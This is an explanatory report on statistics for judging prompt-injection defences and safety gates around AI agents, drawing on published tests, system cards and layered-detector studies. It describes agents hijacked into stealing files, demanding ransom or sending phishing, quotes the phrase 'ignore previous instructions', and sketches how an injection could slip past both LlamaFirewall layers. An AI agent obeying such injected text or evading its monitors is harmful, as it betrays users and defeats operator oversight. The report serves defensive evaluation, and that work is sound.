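If a benchmark omits a category of attack, it gives no miss rate for that category, and the overall average leaves it out. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found such gaps in the AgentDojo benchmark and described them in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. The institute was testing an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. AgentDojo had no attacks that ran a malicious program, stole a user's files in bulk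 or sent personalised phishing emails, so the institute added all three, and the agent frequently followed the malicious instructions.

The existing attacks also lacked effective techniques. The strongest succeeded 11% of the time in AgentDojo's simulated office. Attackers from the institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks, and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

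The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, indicates roughly how much a list of attack techniques leaves out. If f₁ techniques appear exactly once among n attacks, the chance that the next attack uses a technique not on the list is about f₁/n. With 12 such techniques among 200 attacks, that is 6%. The estimate holds only if the next attack comes from the same source. Attacks from a tool that keeps repeating one trick would give a very low figure, but that figure wouldn't predict how often a person would try something new.

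People working independently may find a wider range of techniques. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer with limited time could therefore start with the attacks that beat the most robust models.

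Shared categories would make rates from different developers easier to compare. In November 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). The draft has a separate index for attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

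The definition of an incident can also exclude prompt injections from the count. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as a significant action that breaches an operator's controls and that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this excludes actions caused by a prompt injection. An organisation that tracked only control incidents could therefore report none even if injections had repeatedly hijacked its agents.

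### Weighting by harm

The institute's evaluation also showed why an average over attack tasks can misrepresent risk. Across five tasks, with one attempt at each attack, the average success rate was 57%. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The institute advised evaluators to consider each task's success rate and consequences as well as the average. Stealing the files rarely succeeded but would do great damage, while running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and dangerous. Anthropic has long since replaced the model tested, but the advice applies equally to a detector's miss rates.

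Suppose detector A misses 2% of injections that send an unwanted email and 20% of those that steal files, while detector B misses 20% of the email injections and 4% of the file thefts. If attacks are split evenly between the two kinds, A has the lower overall miss rate, 11% against 12%. But suppose a theft does 50 times as much harm as an unwanted email and every missed attack works. In 100 attacks, the ones A misses would then do 501 units of harm and the ones B misses would do 110, where one unit is the harm done by one email.

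Harm weighting is most useful when the harms differ this widely, and the weights don't need to be precise. B is the better choice whenever a theft does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unwanted email. The choice is harder when two detectors are close or when nobody can put a limit on the harm, as with a malicious script that can start any number of further attacks.

A harm-weighted rate is still an average, and an attacker who wants to do damage can choose the worst category. To account for that attacker, the operator should look at the largest product of miss rate and harm in any one category, which is 10 for A (0.20 × 50) and 2 for B (0.04 × 50).

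Biswas's results show that the worst category can depend on the measure. Prompt Guard 2 missed translation attacks most often. But Biswas also ran the injections on two language models with no other defence, and the emoji attacks worked every time, while the translation attacks worked at most about half the time. Since the detector missed 53% of the emoji attacks, a slightly larger share of them than of the translation attacks would have both got past it and worked. An operator who weighted by harm would probably fix scams first, even though Prompt Guard 2 missed only a third of them, because a scam can cost the user money while a reply in emoji is a nuisance.

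## Attack success on fixed test sets and after repeated attempts

An attack success rate measures the whole agent, including its detector. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. That result is stronger evidence of safety if the attempts differed from one another, the attacks were strong and a real attacker would get few tries.

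### The 720-attempt test

Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not had access to. Each scenario contained an indirect prompt injection, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if, in real use, it would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. The test also covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose Auto-review mode plays a similar role to auto mode. The Codex counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

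| Agent and mode | Successful attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 each | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks | not given | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. In principle, this should have made them more dangerous to Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol. But CAISI found that attacks that beat a weaker model are not especially likely to work on a more robust one. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, the attacks may have been an easy test for them.

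The agents used a generic browser integration built by Trajectory Labs, so the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions were not tested. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete set of safeguards. This matters most for OpenAI, whose model had higher attack success rates on browser tasks. The test used the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

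The difference between the two companies' agents is probably real, but the 42 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because, with ten attempts per scenario, they could all have come from five scenarios. If two equally vulnerable agents differed on five scenarios, the same agent would do better on all five about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger if the successes were spread over more scenarios, but Anthropic's post does not give the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

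### What zero successes show

By the rule of three, if 720 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario share a task, a set of tools and presumably an injected text, so they may not be independent. If the runs of each scenario always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the upper bound would be about 4%.

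The truth is probably between these extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity of runs within a scenario with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same result. With n attempts in total and m per scenario,

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test with no successes cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every run had the same result, but a similar test in which some attacks succeeded can give a rough estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a safety test with ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. If attacks succeeded equally often in each of those 11, ρ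 is about 0.4. With that value, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 1.9%.

The three Claude models faced 2,160 attempts in total, but these used the same 72 scenarios, so the larger number adds little evidence about scenarios outside the test. Ten runs can also miss a weakness in a tested scenario. An attack that works one time in 20 has about a 60% chance of failing in all ten runs.

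All of these bounds assume attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs used. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher Rehberger reported on 26 August that a type of attack outside the fixed set had succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of runs, in sets of five. This does not contradict the finding of zero successes on the fixed set, because the two tests used different attacks. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had asked for more independent confirmation the day after Anthropic published. He agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every action, but he still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

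### How much auto mode added

The models may be the main reason no attacks succeeded with auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have prevented at most about two. Even if auto mode had no effect, a repeat of the test would have no successful attacks about 14% of the time. The test therefore can't show how much auto mode contributed.

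The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about its permission mode, because attacks succeeded often enough with Full Access for a reduction to be measurable. Successful attacks fell from 137 with Full Access to 42 with Auto-review, or by 69%.

The browser test in the Opus 5 system card gives better evidence about auto mode for the same reason. Professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) supplied the attacks, and Anthropic ran them in its Cowork product with and without auto mode.

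| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts in auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode clearly stopped most of these attacks. Without safeguards, an attack worked against Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios. With auto mode on, none of those scenarios remained vulnerable in ten attempts, so the true share that remains vulnerable is probably below about 4%. Sonnet 5 had only nine such scenarios, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 28%, although the table shows 0% for both models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its description doesn't mention the red-teamers adjusting their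 attacks to auto mode.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can try more than once. The formula for false alarms over many checks also gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, if each succeeds with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A low success rate per attempt offers limited reassurance because attackers can try repeatedly. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but that result does not rule out a success rate of 0.4%, which would give an attacker a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

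Published attack success rates usually rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The table compares the published and predicted rates, using figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and, for the other models, from the Opus 5 system card.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
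| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overshoots because it treats every scenario as equally vulnerable. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. Its average success rate is 5%, for which the formula predicts 40% after ten attempts. In fact the attacker almost certainly breaks the one weak scenario and gets nowhere in the rest, so the result is 10%. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average over n scenarios is

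success within k attempts = (1/n) × Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

This cannot exceed the formula's value for the average rate if repeated attempts within a scenario are independent. Once an attacker has broken a weak scenario, further successes there add nothing, and repeated attempts never succeed where pᵢ is 0. The curve levels off at the share of scenarios that the attacks can break.

An operator whose agent does one job faces something like a single scenario, so the average success rate may be far from the rate for that agent. In the example, the attack would fail against nine operators in ten and succeed against the tenth within a few tries.

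The last three rows come from a benchmark that Anthropic calls IPI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which came from a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked across several models, so these are stronger than a random sample of injections. If the 2.0% for Opus 5 is an average over the scenarios, a single scenario where attacks succeeded just over half the time would account for all of it.

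Comparisons between companies on this benchmark need some care because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but reached other developers' models through public services that may have included some. Anthropic also notes that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because participants in the competition had used that model to find the attacks. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol after one attempt (3.1%) than against Opus 5 after 15 (2.0%). That gap is much harder to attribute to chance than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 (2.6% after 15 attempts).

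### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

The Opus 5 card also gives results for Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts in each scenario. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These results are for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Share the formula predicts |
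|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 (58%) | almost 100% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 (50%) | almost 100% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 (7%) | 66% |

Opus 5 has almost the same attack success rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the risks differ. In computer use, where the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, all 15 successes came from one scenario, in which 7.5% of attempts worked. None of the 2,600 attempts on the other 13 scenarios succeeded. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. An operator could perhaps fix the single weakness in computer use, but the weakness in coding seems broader.

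With only 14 scenarios, each one changes the scenario rate by about seven percentage points. VentureBeat, citing an earlier card, reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in computer use worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. It gave the rate by the 200th attempt as 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. The 95% Wilson intervals for these two rates, 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%, overlap widely. For Sonnet 4.6, a Hacker News comment by zmmmmm (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, quotes 8% for one attempt and 50% for unlimited attempts, both with safeguards. These figures are second-hand, but 50% would be seven of 14 scenarios.

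In the Shade tests, turning on Anthropic's injection probe cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, a 70% reduction, and from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use, a 28% reduction. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but the probe may find injected text harder to recognise in screenshots. These reductions do not give the probe's false-negative rate, because the probe may flag an attack that the agent then follows despite the warning, or miss one that the agent would have ignored.

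A safeguard can appear to help by one measure and hurt by the other. With the probe on, the share of coding attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from eight to 11. Both changes could be noise. Which figure is more useful to an operator depends on how much harm a second success would add. The scenario rate is closer to the risk if the first theft of a password does most of the damage, but the rate per attempt also matters if each success empties a different customer's account.

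A model's rank on a fixed benchmark also doesn't reliably predict its rank on other tests. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on IPI, where attacks allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. It did far worse in the browser test without safeguards, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

### Attackers who adapt

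The formula assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be better. If attempt j succeeds with probability pⱼ, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the chance rises by one percentage point with each further attempt, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the chance stayed at 1%, that figure would be 10%. In CAISI's test of an older Claude model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. An attacker would have needed about 14 independent attempts with the existing attack to match the new one's success rate.

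Researchers use "adaptive" in different senses, which makes published results hard to compare. He and colleagues distinguish a defence-adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs attacks for it, from an iterative-adaptive one, who refines an attack by trying it on the target repeatedly. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test had been optimised against a different model, not refined against the agents being tested. In the coding test, Gray Swan's Shade tool was only partly adaptive, because it had learned on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models before Anthropic ran the resulting attacker against newer models. Some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could therefore reflect attacks that suited older models better. For computer use, Anthropic describes the attacker as optimised directly against the test cases.

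A 0% attack success rate can also rise when the test changes. VentureBeat reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, across 200 attempts and without safeguards. The later card gives attack success rates for Opus 4.8 in coding of 7.03% with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. Without extended thinking, the attacker broke 38 of 40 scenarios. The scenarios and the attacker may have changed between the two cards, so these figures do not show that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model. But a developer who relied on the 0% result would not have expected the later rates.

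*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides the most general evidence against relying on fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and attackers who adapted to the defences defeated most of them. Anthropic cites the paper in its card and warns that fixed datasets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

He and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested their own defence, which retrains the agent on a varied collection of attacks. Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf injections succeeded in under half a percent of attempts on average against two small models. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke up to four of 40 tasks. These were hard cases, because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected model. But the adaptive attackers used a model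 with only four billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might break more tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference came from adapting the attacks and how much from repeating them. A researcher could test this by giving a non-adaptive attacker the same number of tries.

Anthropic itself raises a reasonable objection to adaptive tests. In its tests, the attacker optimises against the exact scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. An attack success rate measured over 200 attempts could therefore overstate the danger from someone who sends one email to one company.

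The objection is weaker for attacks on many targets at once. Anthropic notes in the same card that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 1,000 agents read the page, the attacker has in effect made 1,000 attempts without attacking any target twice. An attacker can also subscribe to a commercial agent and practice on it privately, where the eventual victim can't notice the failures. Single-attempt and adaptive rates are therefore both useful, and an operator needs to know which of them a developer has published.

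Earlier system cards also included results from a bug bounty, in which participants attacked Anthropic's latest model directly. This is closer to a real attack than testing with a tool trained on older models. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

### Near-duplicate attacks

A large number of attacks adds little evidence if most are versions of the same one. He et al. looked for such repetition in the attack collections of PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both tools use reinforcement learning, which rewards them each time an attack works, even if it only rewords an earlier one.

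The developers of both tools had tried to prevent this by rewarding variety, but they measured variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could score well on this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To measure variety in technique instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies and had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained attacks from a separate source. If a tool kept discovering useful new techniques, the score should have risen as its collection of successful attacks grew.

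RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one target model and 0.35 on the other. PISmith's score stagnated or declined after the first two of nine stages, although the tool kept collecting successful attacks. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that known strategies don't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The researchers had not checked the grader's ratings against human judgement, and they compared the collections with only one outside family of attacks. They also don't claim that narrow coverage is the only reason the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack.

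The formula for the effective number of attempts applies here too, with techniques in place of scenarios. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 attacks, made up of 50 rewordings of each of 20 techniques, and the correlation between attacks that share a technique is 0.5. The effective number is

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

If none of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 7.4%, compared with 0.3% if the attacks were all independent. Many of them reword the same techniques, so together they are equivalent to only about 39 independent attacks. Another 1,000 rewordings would raise that effective number only to 40, while ten attacks using ten new techniques would raise it more.

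This could also widen the bound for the Trajectory Labs test. The 4% upper bound treats the 72 scenarios as independent, but Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of techniques in them. If there were only 15, equally common, and each worked in every scenario or in none, the upper bound would be 18%. That assumption is extreme because the task and tools also affect whether an attack works, but a list of techniques would let readers judge how extreme it is.

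*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against agents, offers two ways to measure variety. One is coverage of techniques, the share of techniques in a fixed list that produce at least one successful injection. Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes, so the paper compares attack tools at equal sample sizes. The other is the average Jaccard distance between pairs of successful attacks:

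distance = 1 − (techniques the two attacks share / all techniques that either uses)

The average is 0 if every success uses the same techniques and 1 if no two successes share any. The paper labels techniques based on the finished attacks, because a tool told to use one technique may produce an attack that uses another.

Both measures count successful attacks, so they cannot describe a test in which no attack succeeded. In that case, the developer would have to report every technique it tried, preferably with evidence that each had worked against some other model. Without that evidence, the number of techniques could include some that work against no model and therefore don't test the defence. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques a test covered, how well the agent resisted attacks over hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

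## LlamaFirewall: how much two layers miss together

Two layers of defence that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if they fail independently, meaning that an attack that beats the first is no more likely than any other to beat the second. In April 2025, Meta published figures that can be used to check whether this holds for LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards that it used with its own agents. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested the system's two defences against prompt injection separately and together.

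The first layer is Prompt Guard 2, which scans user messages and tool outputs for explicit attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Its predecessor also looked for subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta left those attempts to the second layer, AlignmentCheck. After each step, AlignmentCheck prompts a large language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request, given the agent's reasoning and earlier steps. In one test run, a user asked the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent visited the first site and then opened an unrelated one, and AlignmentCheck flagged that action.

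### What the two layers missed

The researchers replayed stored AgentDojo runs instead of running live agents. In those runs, ten language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had attempted the benchmark's 97 tasks with and without an injection. If either layer flagged any message in a run where an attack had succeeded, the researchers counted the attack as stopped. If either layer flagged any message in a run without an attack, they counted a completed task as lost.

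| | No defence | Prompt Guard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 17.63% | 7.53% | 2.89% | 1.75% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 47.73% | 47.01% | 43.09% | 42.68% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed 42.7% of the successful attacks (7.53/17.63) and AlignmentCheck missed 16.4% (2.89/17.63). If their misses were independent, the attack success rate with both would be

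17.63% × 0.427 × 0.164 = 1.23%

The measured rate was about 40% higher.

All eight rates in the table match whole numbers out of 970 runs, which is ten models times 97 tasks. If that is the number of runs, 171 attacks succeeded with no defence, 73 got past Prompt Guard 2, 28 got past AlignmentCheck and 17 got past both. If the two layers missed attacks independently, we would expect 12 to get past both, only five fewer than the 17 that did. Chance would then produce 17 or more joint misses about 3% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence for overlap because the ten models faced the same tasks.

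Because the two detectors' misses overlap, Prompt Guard 2 catches a smaller share of attacks as a second layer than it does alone. It missed 43% of all the successful attacks but 61% (17 of 28) of those that AlignmentCheck missed. AlignmentCheck alone lost 45 of the 463 tasks that the agents had completed. Adding Prompt Guard 2 still stopped 11 more attacks and lost only four more tasks.

The test was narrow, as Meta acknowledges, because every injection used the same attack template. It also counted a flag raised at any point in the run as a detection, even if the flag came after the harmful action.

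Multiplying rates from different tests would have caused a much larger error than ignoring the overlap. On Meta's own data, Prompt Guard 2 missed 2.5% of English jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and AlignmentCheck missed about 17% of attempts to hijack an agent's goal. Multiplying those rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.4%, but 9.9% of the successful AgentDojo attacks (17 of 171) got past both layers. Most of the difference arises because each layer missed a much larger share of attacks on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2's miss rate also differed between the two agent benchmarks that Liu used in 2026.

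### Joint and conditional miss rates

The joint miss rate is the share of attacks that both layers miss. If the layers miss m₁ and m₂ of the same set of attacks, then

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, zero if their misses are independent, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it in terms of the correlation ρ between the two layers' misses:

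covariance = ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both layers miss 3.7% of attacks, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. If each layer misses 1%, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to 0.31%. A given correlation therefore raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the individual layers are better.

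The joint miss rate can be as high as the smaller of m₁ and m₂, which happens when the other layer also misses every attack that the better layer misses. In Meta's test, the attack success rate with both layers could have been anywhere up to 2.89%, the rate with AlignmentCheck alone.

A second way to write the joint miss rate avoids the correlation:

joint miss rate = m₁ × conditional miss rate of layer 2

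The conditional miss rate is the share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 also misses. If it is 100%, layer 2 adds nothing, however well it does alone. Both formulas assume that either layer can stop an attack on its own, which is not true of the two stages of auto mode's gate.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Engineers faced this problem before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simulated anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with one another.

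In a million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. If all 27 had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests, but this happened in 1,255.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. The first version failed every time the second did, so they failed together 37 times, the most possible.

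Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review an explanation that Eckhardt and Lee had published in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input, then for two versions

joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose each of two detector layers misses 5% of easy attacks and 55% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers' misses are independent on any single attack, both miss 3.25% of attacks (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), most of them hard, rather than the 1% given by multiplying the overall rates.

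Prompt-injection detectors can miss the same attacks for other reasons. Two detectors trained on the same public attacks may both miss a new kind of attack. Two judges that use the same base model may both accept the same excuse for an action. An injection late in a long text would get past both PIGuard and Prismor, which read only the beginning.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. They showed that using different methods reduces joint failures, and in theory can make them rarer than if the versions failed independently. This requires the inputs that are hard for one method to be easier for the other. A detector and an action gate could work this way. An attacker who encodes an injection may hide it from the detector, but the gate would still receive a plain request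 to send money to a stranger. LlamaFirewall's layers also read different messages, yet their misses overlapped slightly more than they would have if the layers failed independently.

A second layer can still help even if its failures are not independent of the first layer's. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's versions were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average doesn't show how reliable a particular combination is.

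### Joint misses measured in 2026

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested action gates on 560 agent actions that a gate should block and measured how often the gates missed the same ones. One gate consisted of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were language models that judged each action.

| Gates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% |
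| Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Haiku and Opus jointly missed 29 actions. Sonnet missed only 17% of the full set, but it missed 26 of those 29, so adding it as a third judge caught only three more. The fixed rules caught 22 of the 26 actions that all three judges missed, close to the share they caught overall.

A DeepSeek model shared misses with the other judges about as strongly as the Claude models did with one another, so using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. This overlap suggests that some actions are hard for language models in general to judge, but Yang could not determine how much of it came from difficulty. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

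A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule gate's misses by 20%, counting actions it sent to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Fixed rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other areas that the standard rules did not target. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are independent. The rules and Opus shared only seven misses, so Yang does not claim to have proved independence. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every gate missed most cases, the rules' misses overlapped much more with the judges' misses.

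*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found an advantage in a fixed check, a filter on the model's output that stopped every leak of secrets in 15,000 attacks. A combination of defences that all relied on the model still allowed some leaks, though it made the worst ones much less severe.

The agent's own resistance to an injection is another layer, and Biswas measured how well it stopped attacks that Prompt Guard 2 had missed. On Qwen2.5-7B, 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, compared with 37% of those the detector caught. The confidence intervals overlap, so the missed attacks were not clearly weaker or stronger. For this detector and model, multiplying the detector's miss rate by the overall attack success rate of 41% would have given a figure close to the actual share of attacks that got past both.

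### Human review as a second layer

Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, and auto mode judged the same commands. The comparison gives enough figures to calculate how much a classifier's misses overlap with people's.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
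| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% (6 of 116) of those that auto mode missed. If the testers' misses were independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, and would have refused six or fewer less than 1% of the time.

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers and auto mode had missed attacks independently, the rate would have fallen to 9.5%, so human review would have added less than half the benefit expected under independence.

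The same overlap matters much less if auto mode is the second layer. Auto mode's classifier blocked 88% of the commands that testers approved (800 of 910), almost the same as its 89% overall. Adding it would help a great deal if an operator already relies on inattentive people, but such people would add little to the protection the classifier already provides.

The study doesn't show why the two layers' misses overlapped, though some commands may have looked less dangerous to both. The testers also reviewed every request in a session, and someone who reviews only a few might pay closer attention.

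A gate's miss rate also depends on how people handle the actions it refers to them. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of allowing or blocking them. Its miss rate would be 1.4% if reviewers refused all 47 and 9.8% if they refused none. If they refused 13.6% of them, as the testers did overall, the miss rate would be 8.7%.

### Attacks aimed at both layers

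Meta, Yang and Anthropic did not test attackers who adapted to both layers. Such attackers would look for attacks that both layers miss, even if those are rare in a fixed test set.

That attacker may have a way past LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that an injection can target AlignmentCheck's language model as well as the agent. To reduce this risk, they exclude tool outputs from AlignmentCheck's input and recommend scanning that input with Prompt Guard 2 first. But the input still includes the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's gate. If an injection led the agent to repeat a misleading justification in words that Prompt Guard 2 did not flag, the same text could get past both layers.

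Testing each layer with attacks designed for it alone does not measure this risk. An attack that beats a detector may fail against a gate, and an attacker may need a different attack to beat the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared testing layers separately with attacking the full system, using seven defences against jailbreaks. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, attacks on the full system succeeded more often than estimated by combining the separately measured rates.

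A claim about two layers therefore needs the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first, preferably including some designed to beat both. If that rate is near 50%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 96 attacks that the first layer missed. The developer needs about 960 attacks in total if the first layer misses 10% of them, and about 9,600 if it misses 1%. Meta's figure for what Prompt Guard 2 adds to AlignmentCheck comes from 28 attacks that AlignmentCheck missed, which gives a 95% interval of 42% to 76% for Prompt Guard 2's miss rate on such attacks.

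## Error budgets: from a miss rate to expected harm

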